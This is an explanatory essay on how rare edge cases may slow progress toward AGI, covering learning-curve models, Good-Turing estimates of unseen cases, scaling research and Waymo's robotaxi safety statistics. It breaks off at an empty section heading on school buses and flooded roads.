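# Long-tail edge cases and the path to AGI: why rare failures may resist scaling

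## What the long tail of rare cases is, and why it is thought to delay AGI

Phil Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a fault his team found in an early perception system for self-driving cars, the software that finds people and objects in sensor data. The system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The developers had apparently trained it without rain or construction zones, so its data included few yellow raincoats or high-visibility vests. The weakness would hardly have shown on a dry day away from roadworks.

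An edge case, or corner case, is a situation that rarely comes up in a system's use and that the system may not handle correctly. Because it is so rare, a single edge case barely affects average performance. The long tail is the full set of these cases, which together make up a noticeable share of the situations a system encounters. On a graph of how often each kind of situation occurs, the common kinds form a peak at one end and the rare ones form a long, low tail.

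Developers have improved AI largely by scaling, which means increasing a model's size, its training data or its computing power. Common cases appear many times in the data, but rare ones appear seldom or never, so a system must generalise to them, which means handling a case correctly without having trained on that kind of case. If it generalises poorly, its failure rate (the share of situations it gets wrong) drops quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Engineers count this progress in nines. Going from 90% to 99% success adds one nine and cuts failures tenfold, and going to 99.9% adds another. Those who expect the long tail to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work at least as well as people do, think that the later nines take far more work than the early ones. They also think that AGI will need several nines in a world more varied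 than any road network.

Alyssa Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents*, used this idea to explain why language and image models were improving quickly while self-driving cars were not. Google had begun its driving project four years before the deep-learning boom, and thirteen years later it had still not deployed the cars at large scale. Vance's main explanation was that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires much more than a good average. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software, has drawn a similar conclusion about the timing of AGI. Robotaxi companies have expanded since Vance wrote, but Koopman observes that driving more miles in more cities also exposes the cars to more edge cases.

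### How much reliability AGI requires

Definitions of AGI differ on how much rare failures matter, and some leave the question open. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and averages test scores across ten broad domains, such as reasoning and memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average can hide very weak performance in one domain behind strength in another, and proposes a mean with an adjustable exponent that penalises uneven scores. A system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets 81% on the ordinary average but zero on the geometric mean, which is one setting of the adjustable mean. Both measures score whole domains, however, so a system that answered 99% of questions correctly in every domain would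 do very well on either, no matter how serious its mistakes on the remaining 1%.

Other writers disagree about how much mistakes should count against a claim of AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they point out that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and that companies which insist on perfect reliability ask more of AI than anyone asks of an individual person. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that "AGI" originally meant robust competence across many environments, including reliable generalisation to new situations and resistance to systematic failure. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has set a stricter standard still. After the release of GPT-5, Analytics India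 Magazine quoted him as saying that chatbots' slips in school mathematics and counting "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system."

People who hold AGI to a strict standard can still expect it soon. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away at the time, but by 2026 he expected it within two to three years, as Tasneem Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the AGI era had already begun, but conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

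*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. Any failure rate likewise depends on the mix of situations it covers. A driving system that fails once in a thousand trips in a dry city may fail far more often in a snowy one.

### Why rare cases are so numerous

Some edge cases involve strange things. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must give way to crossing jet fighters. More edge cases come from unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. Any good set of driving data will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

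*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a single intersection to show how fast combinations of conditions multiply. A description of the intersection has to cover lights, signs, lanes and road users, as well as weather, illumination, colour and texture, and the possible combinations are practically infinite.

Suppose 30 oddities, such as rain, a broken traffic light or a dog off its leash, can each occur in 1% of situations, independently of the rest. The chance that none is present is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 74%, so about 26% of situations contain at least one.

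| Oddities present together | Possible combinations | How often a given combination turns up | Situations with at least this many oddities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 2 | 435 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 1 in 1 million | 0.33% |
| 4 | 27,405 | 1 in 100 million | 0.02% |

Three oddities occur at once in about one situation in 300, but any particular trio occurs only about once in a million situations. A developer who recorded a million random situations would, on average, still have no example of roughly 1,500 of the 4,060 trios.

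Real oddities are not independent. Rain brings umbrellas, glare and yellow coats together, so some combinations are much more common than the table implies and others are rarer. It matters more how many combinations need their own response. If a system that can handle rain and cyclists separately can also handle a cyclist in the rain, it has to learn 30 things rather than thousands of combinations. But knowing the parts is not enough in the case of the stop sign and the pole. Which kind of combination is more common depends on the task and on how well the system generalises, so it can't be determined by counting combinations.

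### Whether fixing one case helps with the next

John Wentworth argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that developers cannot get rid of a long tail of failures by fixing problems as they come up.

Wentworth's first example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It faces $5 million in claims about once a year and $25 million about once a decade, or roughly N million dollars every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent fires of that kind, and within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires. Wentworth says its expected loss is still infinite, because the very largest fires have other causes that these fixes don't address.

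Those figures alone don't show that the expected claim is infinite. It is infinite if the probability density of claims of size x falls off as 1/x^k, with k between 1 and 2. But a natural way to read the example is that claims of N million dollars or more arrive once every N^1.5 months, in which case k is 2.5 and the expected claim is finite. Commenters on the essay also objected that an insurer's liability is capped, which cuts off the tail. Wentworth granted that most real losses are bounded, but replied that the trouble usually comes from the number of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences.

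His second illustration fits that version better. It describes a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, whose remaining faults arise when six of them interact in a new way. Wentworth counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a fault could occur. (His count includes repeats and different orderings of the same subsystems. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, still far too many to inspect.) If 30% of the car's problems are like this, engineers could spend millions of hours on repairs and hardly lower the failure rate, because each patch leaves the other interactions unchanged.

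One commenter answered that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". A billion possible faults might together cause failures on one trip in a million, or on one in ten. Wentworth's count doesn't show which, and his 30% figure is an assumption. The commenter thought that a car that is safe on 99% of trips would fail in more mundane ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

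Another objection was that big technology companies release software full of bugs and fix them as they surface, yet the software is still very valuable. Wentworth agreed, but thought the value of these products does not depend on handling rare cases. His critic suggested thinking in terms of a threshold. A product might win 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, half at 0.01%, and nearly all at 0.001%. On this view, developers have to get the failure rate below a level that varies by field, and in some fields testing and fixing bugs will be enough.

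The same commenter also remarked that an AI system that generalises well would handle the long tail well, or would at least learn as it went along. This challenges the assumption behind Wentworth's case, that every rare problem is different in kind from the others. The assumption often holds when problems are patched by hand. But training on new examples changes a model's behaviour on many inputs at once, including some that nobody has collected, and researchers can measure how far the improvement spreads.

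### Levesque's argument about samples

The AI researcher Hector Levesque also distrusts progress by small steps, for a statistical reason. In an excerpt from his book that Nautilus published as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), he describes an "engineering strategy" of handling the most common cases of some behaviour first, then less common ones, and stopping at perhaps 99.9%. The strategy works for learning to walk, which starts on firm floors and moves on to sand and ice. Levesque argues that it fails when events that are each extremely rare are still significant collectively.

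He asks the reader to estimate the average of a trillion numbers by sampling. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1, with an average of 100. A number near 1 million appears about once in a thousand draws, and the average settles at about 1,000. After a million draws, a value of 10 billion raises the average to about 10,000, where it stays until the sample reaches a billion. The next number is 100 trillion, which raises the average to 100,000. This is the true average, but nothing in the first billion draws indicated it.

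Levesque then treats each number as the deaths a new technology would cause in a year, and compares it with the roughly 36,000 road deaths in the United States in 2012. In 99.9% of simulated years, the technology looks far safer than the roads. After a billion simulations, its average of 10,000 deaths a year still looks better, but one more simulation makes it look worse.

The example works because each new class of outlier is ten thousand times larger than the last but only a thousand times rarer. A single trial can't change the failure rate of a large sample by much, because each trial counts as either a success or a failure. Levesque's warning therefore applies to estimates of total harm. A large random sample can still give a good estimate of how often a system fails, provided the system is used in situations like those sampled.

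According to the Center for Data Innovation's 2017 notice of his book, Levesque's remedy is AI that goes beyond analysing large quantities of data and relies on common sense. Koopman gives an example from driving. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that lay across his path and was too thin for him to see. He did not need to have seen that exact scene before. Koopman believes that machine learning has no common sense and fakes it unevenly at best. Levesque's numbers support only the narrower conclusion that a store of past cases will not be enough. A model might still acquire general knowledge of dogs, leashes and people by training on enough data, or designers might have to supply it in some other way.

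### Rare, hard and costly cases

A rare case need not be hard or dangerous, though discussions of the long tail often treat it as if it were. The distinction matters because rarity, difficulty and danger have different remedies.

Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, ran an experiment that separated rare objects from hard ones. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) calls an object rare if the training data contain too few similar examples, and hard if the sensor data don't make clear what it is. A pedestrian in a Halloween costume is rare even when close by and in plain view, while a parked car almost hidden behind a truck is hard however many parked cars the system has trained on. More data can reduce errors on rare objects but will do little for hard ones.

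In one version of their method, the researchers trained five copies of a detector from different starting points and looked for objects on which the copies disagreed. Disagreement alone picks out both rare and ambiguous objects, so they discarded distant objects and those that had returned few laser points, which left a much higher concentration of rare ones. People then labelled the selected objects for retraining. The full study, which also tested a more direct estimate of rarity, improved detection in rare subcategories by about 31% over a baseline that relied on automatic labels. A problem can also be hard in the everyday sense that it takes great skill, without being ambiguous. To solve an open problem in mathematics, for example, a system may need better reasoning more than it needs further examples.

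Safety engineers commonly define risk as exposure (how often a situation arises) multiplied by severity (how much harm an error in it does). Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training gives every example equal weight, so correcting a harmless error counts as much as correcting a fatal one. An error that does $1,000 of damage on one trip in a hundred and an error that does $10 million of damage on one trip in a million both cost $10 per trip on average, but only the first has much effect on the failure rate. Conversely, a system may fail on thousands of rare cases and do little harm if someone notices and corrects each mistake.

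How much the long tail matters for AGI therefore depends partly on whether, and how fast, failures on rare cases decline as developers scale up their systems, which has to be measured. It also depends on whether people define AGI as requiring more than making these failures uncommon and minor enough to tolerate.

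## How much more data each further cut in failures costs: a worked model

A simple model shows how failures on rare cases could decline as training data grow. In this model, situations come in separate kinds, some far more common than others. A learner handles a kind correctly if it saw that kind at least once in training, and fails on it otherwise. Real systems often handle kinds they have never seen and sometimes fail on familiar ones, but ignoring both at first keeps the arithmetic short.

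### The cost of a nine

In this model, the k-th most common kind of situation has probability c/k^(1+a), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a power law, or Zipf distribution, which word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow. A smaller a makes the tail heavier. The kinds beyond the thousandth together make up 0.06% of situations when a = 1 and 15% when a = 0.25.

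After n random examples, the chance that the learner has never seen a kind with probability p is (1 − p)^n. The unseen mass is the probability that the next situation belongs to a kind absent from the training data. It equals the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's probability times the chance that the learner has never seen it. In this model, the unseen mass is also the failure rate.

We can roughly estimate the unseen mass. After n examples, the learner has almost certainly met any kind much more common than 1 in n and has probably missed any kind much rarer than that. So suppose it has met every kind down to rank K, where the probability is 1/n, and none beyond it. Then K = (cn)^(1/(1+a)). The kinds beyond K have a total probability of about (c/a)/K^a. Substituting for K, we find that the unseen mass falls in proportion to n^(-a/(1+a)).

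Adding another nine of reliability requires cutting the total probability of unseen kinds to a tenth. Because the tail beyond K shrinks as 1/K^a, the learner has to see 10^(1/a) times as many kinds. The rarest of these is 10^((1+a)/a) times rarer than the previous rarest, so the learner needs that many times as much data. The factor is 100 for a = 1, 1,000 for a = 0.5 and 100,000 for a = 0.25.

If there are instead N equally common kinds, the unseen mass is (1 − 1/N)^n, or about e^(-n/N). Each extra nine then takes about 2.3N more examples (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10), however many nines the learner already has. The table gives the number of random examples the learner needs in each case.

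| Success rate | 1,000 equally common kinds | Power law, a = 1 | Power law, a = 0.5 | Power law, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,300 | 48 | 830 | 150,000 |
| 99% | 4,600 | 4,800 | 830,000 | 15 billion |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 480,000 | 830 million | 1,500 trillion |
| 99.99% | 9,200 | 48 million | 830 billion | 150 million trillion |

With a = 1 the learner reaches 90% after only 48 examples, because a few kinds make up most situations. At 99% it needs about as many examples as a learner facing equally common kinds, and at 99.9% it needs seventy times as many. Fast early progress therefore doesn't indicate that further cuts in failures will take few examples.

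Drawing examples at random accounts for much of the data needed, because it mostly yields more of the common kinds. With a = 1, the 608 most common kinds cover 99.9% of situations. A developer who could find one example of each would need 608 examples instead of 480,000, but would have to know what to look for or have a very large record to search.

### Estimating what a system has not met

Nobody knows the value of a for driving or office work, and a developer can't list the kinds of situation that a system hasn't met yet. But a developer can estimate their total probability, the unseen mass, using the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The unseen mass is roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once.

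Suppose a fleet of test cars logs 50 unusual events: 18 sets of roadworks, 12 double-parked vans, 9 cyclists on the wrong side of the road, 6 broken traffic lights, and one each of a loose horse, a fallen ladder, a street parade, a flooded underpass and a runaway shopping trolley. Five of the 50 events are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 10%.

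This works because each event can be treated as a new observation and checked against the other 49. Exactly five of the 50 events are of a kind that the other 49 don't include. In general, a kind with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding up over all kinds gives the formula for the unseen mass after n − 1 observations. The estimate therefore matches that mass exactly on average, whatever the frequencies are, so it doesn't depend on a power law.

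A developer can also watch how the estimate changes as the log grows. If the share of one-off events falls from 10% to 5% with four times as much data, the unseen mass is falling as n^(-1/2), and another nine will take 100 times as much data if the trend continues. If the log has to grow eightfold for the same fall, another nine will take 1,000 times as much.

Five one-off events are too few for a precise estimate, and the method doesn't measure how dangerous the missing kinds are. It also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones. The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a kind. Grouping the horse with some earlier stray cattle as "large animals" lowers the estimate, while distinguishing every event by its exact lighting and layout makes all 50 unique and raises it to 100%. A useful division matches how the system generalises, which a developer can't learn from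 the log.

### From a lookup table to neural networks

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, used this model to explain the observation that a neural network's error falls as a power of the amount of data, often with an exponent below 1/2. Standard theory for models with a fixed number of parameters gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1. Hutter wanted the simplest learner that could produce smaller exponents, and chose a lookup table that stores every example and fails on anything new. He noted that its error is the same quantity Anne Chao studied in 1981 as the probability of discovering a new species.

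Hutter derived the exponent a/(1+a) and confirmed it in simulations with a = 1 and a = 0.1. He then tested real text, using the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The power law fitted the learning curve fairly well at first, but with more data the error fell faster than it predicted, because the sample contained a finite number of words. The same eventually happens with any finite tail, though a developer may never be able to collect enough data to reach that point. If the number of kinds is infinite, even a much thinner tail requires a lot of data. Hutter found that when frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls only as 1/n, so each tenfold cut in error still takes ten times as much data.

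Vitaly Feldman argued in a 2020 paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, that a long tail can make some memorising necessary, even though models that memorise their training data often do badly on new data. An example that is the only one of its kind in the training data may be a mislabelled fluke, or it may belong to a kind that will come up again. The learner can't tell which, and if it ignores all such examples, it will fail on the genuine kinds when they return. In the worked model, the kinds that appear exactly once have a/(1+a) times the total probability of the kinds that never appear, so a learner that ignored them would fail 50% more often with a = 1 and 33% more often with a = 0.5.

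Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he thought it captured a true reason for the power laws. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a version closer to real networks. They suggested that networks learn in discrete pieces called quanta, each a fact or skill that the network either has or lacks. In their model, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, the avoidable part of the loss (the network's average prediction error) again falls as n^(-a/(1+a)).

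Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to say whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. They trained small networks on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. On any single subtask, a network went from failing to succeeding within a narrow range of data, but the average error over all 500 fell smoothly, in line with the theory. Under the theory, a tenfold cut requires about 3,200 times as much data when a = 0.4.

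The assumption that a learner either handles a case or fails on it is only partly right for language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked individual predictions across Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. A few predictions improved abruptly at one size, but most improved at several sizes, as if they drew on several skills.

A power-law curve also doesn't prove that a tail of rare situations produced it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same formula in a general model of experience and traces it to earlier research on debugging, assembly and repair work. It shows that curves of the same shape also arise from averaging over learners who improve at different rates, and from a training algorithm that corrects some parts of its error faster than others. Fitting an exponent to a loss curve therefore measures how fast loss falls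 without measuring the tail of situations the system will meet.

### Why larger models retain rare tasks

The lookup table can store any number of patterns and never loses one. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of unlimited room. It assumes that a model has learned every pattern up to some rank, called the frontier, and almost nothing beyond it. More data, parameters or computing power can each move the frontier outwards, but the scarcest of these determines where it stops. If the number of patterns a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, each further nine takes 10^(1/a) times as many parameters, which is 10 times for a = 1 and 100 times for a = 0.5. The paper also considers learners that must see a pattern several times, instead of once, to learn it. Needing ten sightings raises the data required for every success rate roughly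 tenfold, but leaves the factor between one nine and the next unchanged.

Forgetting, which Novikov's model allows for, can be worse than limited capacity. Suppose a learner has a 99% chance of mastering an unfamiliar kind of case each time it meets one, and a 1% chance of forgetting a familiar kind each time that kind comes up. Its success rate levels off at 99%, and no amount of data will raise it to 99.9%.

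Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that forgetting helps explain why small networks fail on rare tasks. They trained simple networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Wide networks learned the rare tasks, but narrow ones did not, even with ten times as much training. Because all the tasks share the same parameters, training a narrow network on the common tasks keeps changing those parameters and overwrites what the network learned from rare examples. A wide network soon fits the common tasks well, so they cause only small changes, and what it learned from a rare example lasts until the next one.

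To check this explanation, the researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each batch but forgot it before the next. Wide networks kept some of what they had learned and built on it.

They then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text. One was to compare arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The insertion rate ranged from about a thousand examples per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also solved examples held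 back from training, so they had learned more than a list of answers. For the comparison task, grouping the same number of examples into larger, less frequent bursts increased the models' loss.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the average was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, though it varied widely between batches, and below 0.0001 in a model with a billion parameters. The results show that adding data is not enough if the model is too small to retain what it learns. These models are small by current standards and the tasks are artificial, so we can't infer how well the largest models retain rare skills. The researchers also point out that making a rare task more frequent in the training data may be a more efficient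 way to teach it than building a larger model.

### When learning one case helps with others

The most doubtful assumption in the worked model is that learning from one kind of case doesn't help with any other. Addition is a counterexample. A lookup table needs an entry for each of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but a system that has learned to add column by column can handle them all.

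How much such transfer helps depends on whether it improves with experience. Suppose a learner gets 90% of unseen kinds right because they resemble familiar ones. Its failure rate is a tenth of the lookup table's at every amount of data, a gain of one nine. But the next nine still requires 100 times as much data with a = 1, or 1,000 times with a = 0.5. Suppose instead that the share of unseen kinds it gets wrong shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/3) as it learns. With a = 0.5, the unseen mass also shrinks as n^(-1/3), so the failure rate falls as n^(-2/3). Each nine then requires about 32 times as much data instead of 1,000.

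Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied transfer in artificial data generated by a grammar. A label expands into symbols, which expand into further symbols, and a network sees only the final string. In one of their setups, 1,250 rules generate 390,625 possible strings. They made some rules more common than others, according to a power law, and trained networks to work out the label from the string.

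The networks learned the rules and did not need to see every string. Even so, after a long early phase, their error fell as n^(-a/(1+a)), the same formula as for the lookup table, except that a now describes the frequencies of the rules. The network has to recognise every part of a string, so a rare rule anywhere in it can cause an error. Sharing rules between cases greatly reduced the number of things to learn, but the rare rules still formed a long tail.

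Cagnetta and colleagues got a different result when they had networks predict the last symbol of a string from the others, which is closer to how language models train. The depth and branching of the grammar then determined how fast the loss fell over the long run, and the frequencies of the rules affected only the details. So a power law in how often things occur need not determine how much more data each improvement in language modelling takes. Hutter had also expected generalising learners to behave differently, because the way they divide the world into kinds probably changes as they see more data.

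The lookup table is a good guide only where each combination of driving conditions needs its own response, as with the worker holding the stop sign. Where combinations share rules, the tail of those rules matters instead, and it could be much shorter.

### Growing resources and the time per nine

Even if each nine multiplies the data required, progress need not slow down, because resources can multiply too. Suppose training data double every year and the failure rate falls as n^(-b). A nine is a tenfold cut in failures, and 10 is 2^3.32, so each nine takes 3.32/b doublings, or 6.6 years for a = 1, 10 years for a = 0.5 and 16.6 years for a = 0.25. For a given a, every nine takes equally long. Karpathy's claim that every nine takes about the same amount of work fits this pattern if he means years of effort by a growing industry. If data instead grow by a fixed amount each year, each nine takes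 many times longer than the one before.

The supply of text may not keep doubling. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers will increasingly train on the same text several times. They trained models of five sizes on four amounts of distinct text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, and compared formulas for the resulting loss. The best formula extends the quanta model. Fitted to the results for the three smaller amounts of text, it predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the standard Chinchilla formula, which treats model size and data as separate influences.

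In their fitted formula, the avoidable loss of a model of unlimited size is proportional to the amount of distinct text raised to the power −0.125. A tenfold cut would therefore take 100 million times as much text, or about 27 doublings. This is a long extrapolation from a fourfold range of data, and it concerns loss on text rather than failure rate. Better training can replace some data. Xu and colleagues found that hiding random words in the input as an additional training exercise was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

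### OpenAI's loss record and what an average can hide

Recent results from OpenAI show that loss can fall much faster than past trends suggest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of log-perplexity and proposed it as a shared measure for comparing developers' models and informing safety standards. Log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each next token in held-out text. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of data from its own codebase.

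*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They estimated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record as evidence that pretraining still yields gains. If loss follows a power law and resources grow steadily, loss should fall by less each year as it approaches its floor.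 An acceleration means that OpenAI's resources grew faster, or that its methods now get more out of them.

Failures on rare cases may not have fallen at the same pace, because they hardly affect an average. Suppose a kind of mistake affects one token in a million and adds 10 to the loss on that token. Eliminating it would lower the average loss by 0.00001, or about half an hour's progress at the 2026 rate. Michaud and colleagues found that most of the Pythia models' average loss came from tokens the models predicted very badly. Some such tokens, like the name a programmer picks for a new variable, are hard for any predictor, and a bad guess there does no harm. OpenAI's test data also come from one company's code, so they can't show how a model handles rare situations elsewhere.

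In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how an average can improve while rare cases do not. They trained models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others, and measured the loss separately for four frequency classes. As the models grew, the loss on the most common facts fell first. Small models still got facts below a certain frequency wrong even after thorough training, and only larger models could learn the rarest facts.

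Average loss can also understate progress. OpenAI reported that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, although its loss was only about 0.15 below GPT-4's. The company also noted that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not lower the model's perplexity. A model that catches its mistakes this way can fail less often on rare cases with no change in its pretraining loss.

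## Waymo's robotaxis: few serious crashes, and rare errors that recur

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. But since September 2025 the cars have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and some of these errors recurred after Waymo had tried to fix them.

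### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The counts in the first three rows of this table follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The other counts come from its breakdown by crash type.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
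| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit its car. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

To calculate the expected number, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and mileage for the areas where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, they gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Finally, they raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, a figure from a federal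 study.

If the researchers made that last adjustment by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the human rate without it would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such adjustment.

The city makes more difference. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The overall reduction of 82% partly reflects how many of the miles were in San Francisco.

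Beating the benchmark may be a modest achievement, because it includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

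The drop in injury crashes doesn't seem to be only a result of robotaxis driving empty between trips. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. The comparison still has limits, since the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also runs the comparison itself, although its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and outsiders can download the data.

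With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the count substantially. If crashes occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, which is 85% to 99% below the 58 expected. So Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes on city streets than the average for human drivers.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

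Deaths are rarer still, and a simple rule shows how many miles it takes to put an upper limit on their rate. Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles with no fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

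Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Each fatal crash in the count raises the distance required, even if the robotaxi did nothing to cause it.

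| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate after n miles | Bound after 271 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so its comparison contains at most three fatal crashes. For any number from zero to three, the upper bound is above the human rate in RAND's calculation. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths and covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

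The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, if the remaining crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the test can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

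The 3/n rule also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from every version. A new version can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed, as happened with school buses.

### School buses and flooded roads

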